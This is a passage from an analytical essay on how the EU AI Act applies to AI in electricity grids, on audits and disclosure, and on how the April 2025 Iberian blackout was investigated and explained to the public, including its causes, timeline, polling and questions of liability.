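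A system already on the market in December 2027 falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption applies to a whole model of equipment, so a supplier that sells its first grid controller in November 2027 could sell an identical one to a private utility in 2032 without meeting the high-risk duties. This matters especially for grids, where equipment can stay in service for decades. It is less clear whether the exemption still covers a learned model that the utility retrains every month without changing its design.

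The European Union also changed its definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

It can be hard to tell whether a particular grid tool counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, treats AI that detects unusual patterns in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. In a later example, it treats AI that detects such patterns for an operator to check as not high-risk. Many control-room tools would fit both descriptions.

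The European Commission also excludes a system that warns the control room of possible power cuts. It reasons that the system is only one safeguard among several and that a false warning wouldn't cause a power cut. But it doesn't address missing warnings there, which were the problem for FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

Another excluded example is a system that forecasts grid imbalances. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but finds no direct link between the system and potential harm. Under the new definition, a lawyer could argue that a forecast that could destabilise a grid is a safety component even if it is only meant to help with planning.

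According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines count a system as high-risk only if its user is an organisation that its government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at its neighbour. Utilities don't have to tell their AI suppliers whether they have been designated, and can require in the contract that the product meet the high-risk rules. This keeps sensitive information private without lowering the standards for the equipment. But unless the utility or the government publishes the designation, customers can't tell whether the high-risk rules apply to software that affects them.

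### Fixed-rule systems outside the Act

The first condition in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) is that the system must be an AI system. The AI Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, covers a machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

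The EU's AI Act therefore doesn't cover ordinary load-shedding relays, mechanical governors, or software that only calculates area control error from its formula. Anyone who wants to know about these has to rely on energy law and the energy regulator.

A system built on human-written rules can still fall under the Act, however. An expert system combines many such rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down individually, for example by working out from a dozen alarms which line has failed. The Omnibus includes expert systems in its list of AI types for outside assessors. That list sorts AI systems by type and doesn't decide what counts as AI, so its entry for AI based on "search and optimisation" doesn't settle whether the Act covers dispatch software that searches for the cheapest combination of power stations. Earlier Commission guidance excluded some established optimisation methods.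 A utility would need legal advice about its own software.

### Relying on checks that someone else makes

Most people couldn't interpret a grid's confidential details, so they rely on other people's checks. An inspector compares equipment with a published standard, a regulator can punish failures, and the public sees the result. Customers then only have to judge whether the inspector is competent, independent and free to report bad news, which is easier than judging the equipment themselves.

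Hall and colleagues argue that such arrangements matter most for technology that people don't understand and can't avoid, such as banking systems. The grid is similar. Their argument rests on the experience of security specialists, who have learned to invite outsiders to look for flaws, not on measurements of how much the public trusts the results.

Checks often fail because the inspector depends on the company or sees only what the company chooses to show. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding a European certificate for its quality system. The German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It didn't examine the implants or the business records that might have revealed the fraud, so patients could learn very little about what the implants contained from the certificate,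 even though it was accurate about the paperwork.

The European Union's AI Act provides for outside assessors of biometric systems, but not of the other high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The supplier of a safety component for an electricity grid therefore assesses its own compliance, as the Hornsea wind farm did for Britain's grid rules. National authorities can inspect the component later. A utility can reduce the risk of relying on the supplier's assessment by paying for an independent test or requiring one in the purchase contract.

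A small inspection can miss a serious problem even when the inspector is honest. If four of the sample utility's 30 relays are broken and an auditor tests three at random, the chance that she finds none of the broken ones is

(26 × 25 × 24) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28) = 64%

Testing 15 relays would reduce this to 5%. A published certificate should therefore state how many relays were tested and who chose them. If the utility knows in advance which three the auditor will visit, even a perfect result provides almost no evidence about the others.

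Incident reports can reveal problems between inspections, but only if somebody recognises them and is willing to report them. Under the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. A utility that restored power after 40 minutes might argue that the disruption wasn't irreversible, although a death or serious injury would still require a report. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses needs a lower threshold.

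Confidentiality can increase how much the public learns. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and dangerous situations to a programme run by NASA. Pilots have less reason to hide what went wrong because NASA has no power to punish them and removes identifying details from their reports, many of which it publishes in a searchable database. Something similar could work for control-room staff who override an automatic system or notice it behaving strangely. On a small grid, however, removing names might not be enough, since everyone in the industry may know which control room was involved.

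### Whether disclosure increases trust

Evidence is mixed on whether openness makes customers trust companies more, and none of the experiments below concerned automatic grid control. In a 2013 study in the Netherlands and South Korea, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that transparency had mostly weak and sometimes negative effects on trust in government.

The amount and type of information people receive can affect their trust. In 2016 René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course where an algorithm adjusted the marks that students gave each other. Students whose marks were lower than expected trusted the system less, unless they received a short explanation of how it worked. Adding the raw marks and the details of the calculation removed the benefit. The study was small, and a disappointing mark is different from a power cut. Even so, it supports telling customers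 the reason for a decision before giving them data, and making more detail available to anyone who wants it.

Disclosing the use of AI can lower trust even when nothing has gone wrong. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in 2025 in which people who disclosed that they had used AI for their work were trusted less. Trust fell further when someone else exposed them. A utility therefore has a practical reason to publish its own AI inventory before a journalist does, though the trust lost through disclosure explains why some would prefer to say nothing.

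Raimi and Carrico found that people who knew more about smart meters tended to worry more about the meters' effects on health. This is weaker evidence that information can lower trust, since people who were already worried may have read more about the meters.

A utility should judge a disclosure by whether it helps customers tell if the utility deserves their trust, not only by whether it raises average trust. Suppose two utilities have the same number of customers and are each trusted by 60% of them, but only one has sound emergency protection. After customers read an independent auditor's summary about their utility, trust rises to 70% at the sound utility and falls to 35% at the unsound one. Average trust has fallen from 60% to 52.5%, but customers' trust now matches the condition of the equipment much better. Researchers could test for this effect by randomly assigning people to read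 a favorable audit report about an invented utility, an unfavorable one, or no report. If trust barely differs between readers of the favorable and unfavorable reports, the reports aren't helping people judge the utility, even if both groups say they feel reassured.

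## Explaining a failure to the public

When a system fails, people want to know what happened, who was responsible and whether it could happen again, and many form an opinion long before anyone has the evidence to answer. The best-documented recent example is the blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply at 12:33. Restoring it took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to the trade website Digital Substation. At least eight people may have died from causes such as candle fires and generator fumes.

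European law requires an expert panel to investigate any blackout this serious. ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, set one up two weeks after the blackout. The panel published a factual report 158 days after the blackout and a final report after 326 days. The blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, according to the panel's summary for journalists, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

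### How the voltage got out of control

Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment many times a second without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long power lines supply it whenever they are switched on, and absorb more of it as they carry more current. Voltage therefore tends to be high when the grid is lightly loaded.

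The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning but stayed within the permitted range, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report to engineers. Soon after noon, and again at about 12:20, oscillations made the grid's frequency and voltage rise and fall. One, which the panel traced to a power converter, repeated about every 1.6 seconds, and the other, between distant parts of the European grid, about every 4.8 seconds.

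Spanish and French operators calmed the oscillations by switching on extra lines, reducing the power flowing between the two countries and changing the control mode of the direct-current link between them. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Shortly after 12:32 the voltage started to climb quickly, as Albustami and Taha describe in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), an engineering paper since updated to use the final report.

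| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW | Albustami and Taha |
| 12:32:57 | A relay near Granada disconnected a transformer that was delivering 355 MW | Gouverneur |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz, delivering 727 MW, disconnected | ENTSO-E |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces, delivering 928 MW, disconnected | ENTSO-E |
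| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell and the Iberian grid lost step with the rest of Europe | ENTSO-E |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected | ENTSO-E |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stopped sending power to France | Gouverneur |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout was complete | Digital Substation |

Spain's prime minister spoke of a collapse in five seconds, while other accounts give about 30 or 90, mostly because they start and stop counting at different points. The table covers 89 seconds. The last link to France was lost 27 seconds after the Granada disconnection, and the alternating-current lines were lost five seconds after the disconnections near Badajoz.

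This cascade was driven by rising voltage rather than overloaded lines. The plant near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, which helped hold the voltage down. When the relay disconnected the plant, the voltage rose further, and relays at other plants disconnected them too.

The earlier fall in wind and solar output had a similar effect. Spanish rules required these plants to keep a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed depended on their output, not on the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.2 megavars, for every megawatt it generates. Albustami and Taha calculate that the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption just as the grid needed more of it.

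Load shedding started automatically when the frequency fell, but it couldn't stop the collapse. It is designed for a grid that is short of power, and disconnecting customers and pumps lightens the load on the lines, which can push the voltage even higher. According to Albustami and Taha, the relays on the high-voltage network worked correctly. Testing them the week before would probably have found no fault, because a test with an artificial frequency signal doesn't check whether load shedding suits the emergency. The panel recommended updating load-shedding plans to account for fast changes in voltage.

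### Slow manual control and fast automatic relays

Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power. These are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high and disconnect when it is too low. Operators had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage dipped. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' total capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

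The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically, such as suitably controlled generators and converters, could have helped by then.

But people had made other decisions hours or years before the blackout. A power station in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. The system operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced it overnight, then decided in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. Conventional power stations had to meet their reactive power targets only 75% of the time, and faced no financial penalty for missing them.

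The automatic relays were fast enough, but many had settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements. The high-voltage side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV) when its relay acted, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. Relays at some plants measured the voltage within the plant's own network, where it could be higher than on the main grid. An operator watching only the main grid might not have known that a plant was about to disconnect.

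Spain's voltage limit also left little room for error, while Portugal's was 420 kV. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a legal blog's extract from the final report, shows that the remaining margin disappeared quickly. The voltage exceeded 440 kV, or 1.1 times its normal value, for only 16 seconds. The official incident scale counts voltage that high as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the blackout in Spain was recorded without a separate voltage violation.

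The panel's diagram of causes doesn't include artificial intelligence, and fixed rules are enough to explain the relays' behaviour. The panel also didn't blame any single technology. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That is a fair summary, as long as it isn't taken to mean that wind and solar plants played no part. They reduced their output quickly, couldn't respond to the voltage and disconnected in large numbers, but they were following a rule that people had written and could change.

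Some details of the incident will probably remain unknown. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it couldn't explain some early disconnections because the plants' owners had no recordings of the faults. Other recordings had inaccurate timestamps, so the panel couldn't always establish which event came first.

### What people believed two days later

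On 29 and 30 April 2025, CIS, Spain's public polling institute, telephoned 1,752 adults in mainland Spain about the blackout of 28 April. *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025) reports what they thought had caused it, based on what they knew at the time. The most common answer, given by 46.2%, was an accident or a fault in the electricity system. Another 26.6% named a deliberate act, such as a cyberattack, 10.7% gave another cause and 15.9% didn't know. CIS puts the margin of error at 2.4 percentage points, assuming a simple random sample, though the survey also used quotas for age and sex.

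Respondents who chose an accident or fault were closest to the truth, but their answer doesn't show that they understood what had happened, because it could mean a fallen tree, a broken computer or relays that disconnect power stations at the wrong moment. CIS didn't ask whether people or automatic equipment had acted.

More than a quarter of respondents suspected a deliberate act, which was reasonable at the time. On the day of the blackout, the president of Andalusia suggested that a cyberattack was likely. The next day, Red Eléctrica said it had found no sign of an intrusion, while the prime minister refused to rule anything out and a national court judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. People answering the CIS survey that evening had therefore heard conflicting accounts from officials.

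False stories spread while the cause of the blackout was unknown. News organisations around the world repeated a claim, attributed to the Portuguese system operator REN, that a rare atmospheric phenomenon had shaken the power lines. REN denied saying it. A fake news message quoted the president of the European Commission as blaming a Russian cyberattack. In 1947 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that rumours spread most when a subject matters to people and the evidence is ambiguous. Although this is more a rule of thumb than a measured law, an unexplained blackout meets both conditions.

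Rumours were also hard to check. More than half of CIS's respondents said telephones were among the things they had missed most. Radio still worked, and 62.1% listened to it for news at some point, but only 41.7% of those listeners, or about 26% of adults, did so within the first hour of the blackout.

Most respondents (59.6%) thought the government's information that day was insufficient. Of this group, 38.4% wanted more about the causes, which nobody could yet have explained properly, while 26.3% wanted to know when the power would return and 24.1% wanted officials to appear sooner. The government could have done more that day for the last two groups, about 30% of all respondents, without knowing the cause.

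No published poll appears to have repeated the CIS question about the cause since the final report. A new poll that repeated it would show whether the 326-day investigation had changed what people believed. The poll should add an answer option for automatic equipment disconnecting power stations, and ask half the respondents the original version so that their answers can be compared with the earlier results.

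### Statements and blame over the next year and a half

The factual report was not the first official account. The table shows when the main bodies spoke. CNMC is Spain's competition and energy regulator.

| Days after the blackout | Who | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prime minister; ENTSO-E | The cause was unknown; some areas had power again |
| 1 | Red Eléctrica; prime minister; national court | No sign of an intrusion; nothing ruled out; an inquiry into sabotage |
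| 11 | ENTSO-E | A provisional timeline |
| 50 | Spanish government | Excessive voltage with several causes, and no evidence of a cyberattack |
| 51 | Red Eléctrica | Its own account, which stressed failures at power stations |
| 158 | Expert panel | A detailed sequence of events, without root causes |
| 325 | CNMC | Recommendations, without naming anyone responsible |
| 326 | Expert panel | Root causes and recommendations, without assigning liability |
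| 584 | Spanish press | CNMC had calculated the first fines |

WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout* describes the government's public version, which left out confidential material. Anyone could find the immediate cause within two months of the blackout, but the companies involved gave different answers about who was to blame.

In June 2026, three months after the final report on the 2025 Iberian blackout, the president of Aelec, the large utilities' association, again blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. She argued that it had run the grid on the day of the blackout with less conventional generation than on any other day of the year, and had ignored earlier warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Politicians meanwhile argued over whether Spain relied too much on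 renewables and should keep its nuclear power stations, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026).

A company can mislead the public without saying anything false by mentioning only the causes that others were responsible for. The panel found that voltage control, generators' behaviour, relay settings and the rules had all contributed. A utility might discuss only Red Eléctrica's planning, while Red Eléctrica might discuss only the power stations that failed to control voltage. A journalist could ask each company which of the panel's findings concern its own equipment or decisions.

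### How CrowdStrike explained a failure in 18 days

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and within hours its chief executive said publicly that it was not a cyberattack. The company published a preliminary review after five days and a root cause analysis after 18.

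The cause was fairly easy to describe. The update required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but another part of the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing piece, it read memory it shouldn't have, and the computer crashed. Earlier tests missed the mistake because they accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the software never looked for it.

CrowdStrike had several advantages over the Iberian blackout panel in explaining its failure. It had written both the software and the update, so it already held most of the evidence. Engineers could reproduce the crash repeatedly on a spare computer, whereas the panel could not repeat the blackout to test a theory. Part of the explanation also served as repair instructions, because customers needed to know which file to delete. Outside specialists could examine the faulty file themselves, which made it risky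 for the company to give a false account.

The Iberian panel had 49 members and depended on records from many companies. The complexity of the grid explains only part of the delay. Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but several Spanish network and generating companies did not, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). Gouverneur says this slowed the investigation, which was originally meant to finish sooner. The panel still published its factual report before the legal deadline of 28 October.

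CrowdStrike published its account quickly, but it was investigating itself, and it chose the two outside firms it hired to review its software. A utility that controls all the evidence could also publish quickly, but it should say plainly that no independent investigation has checked its account yet.

Companies that run the grid and its power stations can prepare for a failure so that the investigation is faster. Power station operators can keep fault recordings with accurately synchronised clocks, and network companies can agree on a format for sharing them. Regulators could test these preparations after an ordinary fault by asking every company nearby to send its recordings within a week. If Spanish regulators had run this test before 2025, they would at least have found out which plants had no recordings.

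### What to say on the first day

The first statement should separate what officials know from what they don't. Admitting uncertainty needn't reduce trust much. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested how readers respond when told a figure is uncertain. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while vaguer wording lowered it more. The experiments dealt mainly with figures such as unemployment rather than emergencies, but they suggest that "between 6 and 16 hours" is better than "it is hard to say".

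The statement below is invented, but it uses facts that were public on the afternoon of the Iberian blackout.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| What we know | Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33. Some areas in the north and south have it back. |
| What we don't know | We don't know why it happened. Specialists are checking for a cyberattack but have not finished. |
| When power may return | Some places may have power within a few hours; others may have to wait until tomorrow morning. |
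| What to do now | Keep generators outdoors and never leave candles unattended. Call the emergency number only if someone is in danger. |
| Next update | At 20:00 on national radio, even if we have nothing new to report. |

Red Eléctrica estimated that afternoon that restoring power would take six to ten hours. Full restoration took 16 hours, though most customers had power sooner. A wider range would have helped people decide whether their refrigerated medicine would last the night.

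Officials should avoid offering a single cause early, because people may go on using it after a correction. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later correction said the cupboard was empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, but they did so less when the correction also gave another cause.

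If officials blame a blackout on a cyberattack and withdraw the claim a day later, people may keep believing it, because officials usually have no other cause to offer that early. If officials instead say that they are checking for an attack and have no result yet, people learn that the question has an answer and that someone is looking for it, which they would not learn from a refusal to rule anything out.

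### Publishing a timeline, then correcting it

A timeline of a failure can come out long before anyone agrees on the causes, because instruments record when a line disconnected but not who should have prevented it. ENTSO-E published its first timeline of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 9 May 2025, 11 days after the event. It came with a warning, reproduced in Modern Power Systems, that it was preliminary and subject to the results of the investigation.

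Later findings supported much of that first timeline. It listed an estimated 2,200 MW of generation as disconnecting within about 20 seconds, starting at 12:32:57. The three events that the panel later identified add up to 2,010 MW (355 + 727 + 928). The fall in frequency suggested that the third event exceeded 1,100 MW, which would bring the total to about 2,180 MW.

The first timeline started counting lost generation too late. The factual report added an estimated 525 MW that the grid had lost in the minute before the Granada disconnection. Readers of the first timeline might have thought the trouble began with one transformer, when the voltage had already been climbing. Anyone who publishes a timeline should therefore explain why it starts where it does.

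Others published early accounts without access to confidential records. Researchers in Germany wrote *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) in two weeks from public data, and warned that some of it might prove wrong. The American laboratory NREL rated its confidence in each of its findings, given the available data. Such ratings are more useful than a general warning because readers can see which parts of the account are likely to change.

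Grid operators can publish their findings even faster. After a storm blacked out the state of South Australia on 28 September 2016, the Australian market operator published a preliminary report in seven days, which said that 315 MW of wind generation had disconnected. The final report raised the figure to 456 MW and identified the cause as a protection setting that reduced output at some wind farms after several voltage dips in a short time. The operator hadn't known about the setting. Politicians had started blaming wind power almost immediately, and those who said wind farms were involved were right, but the problem could be fixed by changing the setting.

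Corrections should be easy to find. If a utility changes a figure on its website from 315 to 456 without comment, someone who saved the first version may suspect a cover-up. It is better to leave the old figure visible and add the date and reason for the change. Johnson and Seifert's results suggest that the reason matters most, because it gives people a replacement for the old explanation.

### Choosing investigators who were not involved

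Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian system operators, which the blackout hadn't affected, led the Iberian panel. But ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists representatives of Red Eléctrica, REN and CNMC among the panel's members. Excluding them completely would have been a mistake, since they know how their own grids and rules work. Investigators can take evidence from them without letting them decide the conclusions.

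CNMC is a harder case because it approves many of the grid's operating rules. According to El Periódico's *La CNMC propone un ‘macroplán antiapagón’* (2026), critics accused it, before the final report came out, of failing to approve changes that Red Eléctrica had requested for years to make the grid more stable. In its own report, CNMC insisted that the existing rules and tools had been sufficient to prevent the blackout. This may be true, but it is also the conclusion that suits CNMC best. The expert panel found that the rules needed to change, which doesn't contradict CNMC outright but puts more of the responsibility on those who write them.

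ENTSO-E isn't entirely independent either. Its members are system operators, including Red Eléctrica, and they may share an interest in finding that generators behaved badly. Having regulators from a dozen countries on the panel reduces this risk, though regilators have interests of their own. A panel could reduce it further by publishing any member's disagreement with the conclusions and giving outside engineers enough data to repeat its main calculations.

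### Reporting whether anyone carried out the recommendations

The panel made 21 recommendations, according to Digital Substation, and CNMC proposed about 20 measures of its own. A list like this can make people think the problem is fixed when the work has barely started. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, publishes the status of each of its recommendations and whether it finds the response acceptable, so anyone can look up which ones a company or regulator rejected.

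In June 2025, Spain's regulator, the CNMC, updated the rules so that more power stations, including wind and solar plants, could respond directly to changes in voltage. It has also asked some renewable plants to change their output more slowly. But a new rule is only the first stage, and the public would learn more from the number of plants that now control voltage automatically and have passed a test.

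After a blackout, operators have to restore the grid gradually, because supply and demand must grow together. They start with power stations that can run without electricity from the grid, many of them hydroelectric, and then connect others. Because recovery depends on these first stations, the panel recommended testing them every three years or after important changes to their controls.

CNMC, Spain's competition regulator, inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one local network company, and completed its report on 30 September 2026. According to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, CNMC judged the 2025 power restoration "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the whole process. Some stations in the restoration plans weren't available on the day, so operators had to use others. The successful restoration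 had hidden this weakness in the plans, and the public learned of it 17 months later because CNMC reviewed what had happened.

### Whether liability discourages candour

Companies have a reason to say little after a failure, because anything they admit may help someone suing them. Spanish energy companies were waiting for CNMC's report before starting a legal battle with Red Eléctrica over compensation, according to OKdiario's *La CNMC no culpa a nadie del apagón*. A lawyer could reasonably have advised Red Eléctrica to keep quiet.

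CrowdStrike published its analysis anyway, and Delta Air Lines sued it that October. A single example cannot show whether the explanation made the lawsuit more likely, since Delta had cancelled thousands of flights and would have had a reason to sue regardless.

Hospitals provide better evidence about the effects of admitting mistakes. The University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate medical mistakes, disclose them to patients and offer compensation when the hospitals were at fault. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere too, but the surge in lawsuits that many had feared did not happen. A blackout is different because it affects millions of people at once. If admitting a mistake raised the chance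 that each of a million customers would claim €100 by one percentage point, the expected cost would be €1 million.

The usual remedy is to separate finding out what happened from deciding who pays. American courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, although they can use factual evidence that its investigators collected. The Iberian panel said its report didn't assign liability, and left that to national authorities. CNMC's chair told the Spanish Senate that the commission would also keep its recommendations separate from its penalty cases, according to El Español's *La CNMC apunta a que el apagón tuvo múltiples causas* (2026).

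Separation makes people wait longer to learn who broke the rules. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that CNMC expected to finish about fifty cases in March 2027, almost two years after the blackout, and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. By December 2026, it had calculated the first fines, mostly for minor breaches. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that only three cases were in the most serious category, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. A regulator can at least show people that the cases are progressing by publishing the accusations against each company, the company's reply and the expected decision date.

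Protecting an investigators' report from use in court also doesn't help if companies withhold the evidence. All the Spanish plant owners who couldn't explain their early disconnections told the panel that they had no fault recordings. They may have been telling the truth, but a company that had deleted an embarrassing recording could have given the same answer. Regulators could require power stations to send their recordings automatically to an independent archive within minutes of a fault, before the owners had time to decide whether to withhold them.
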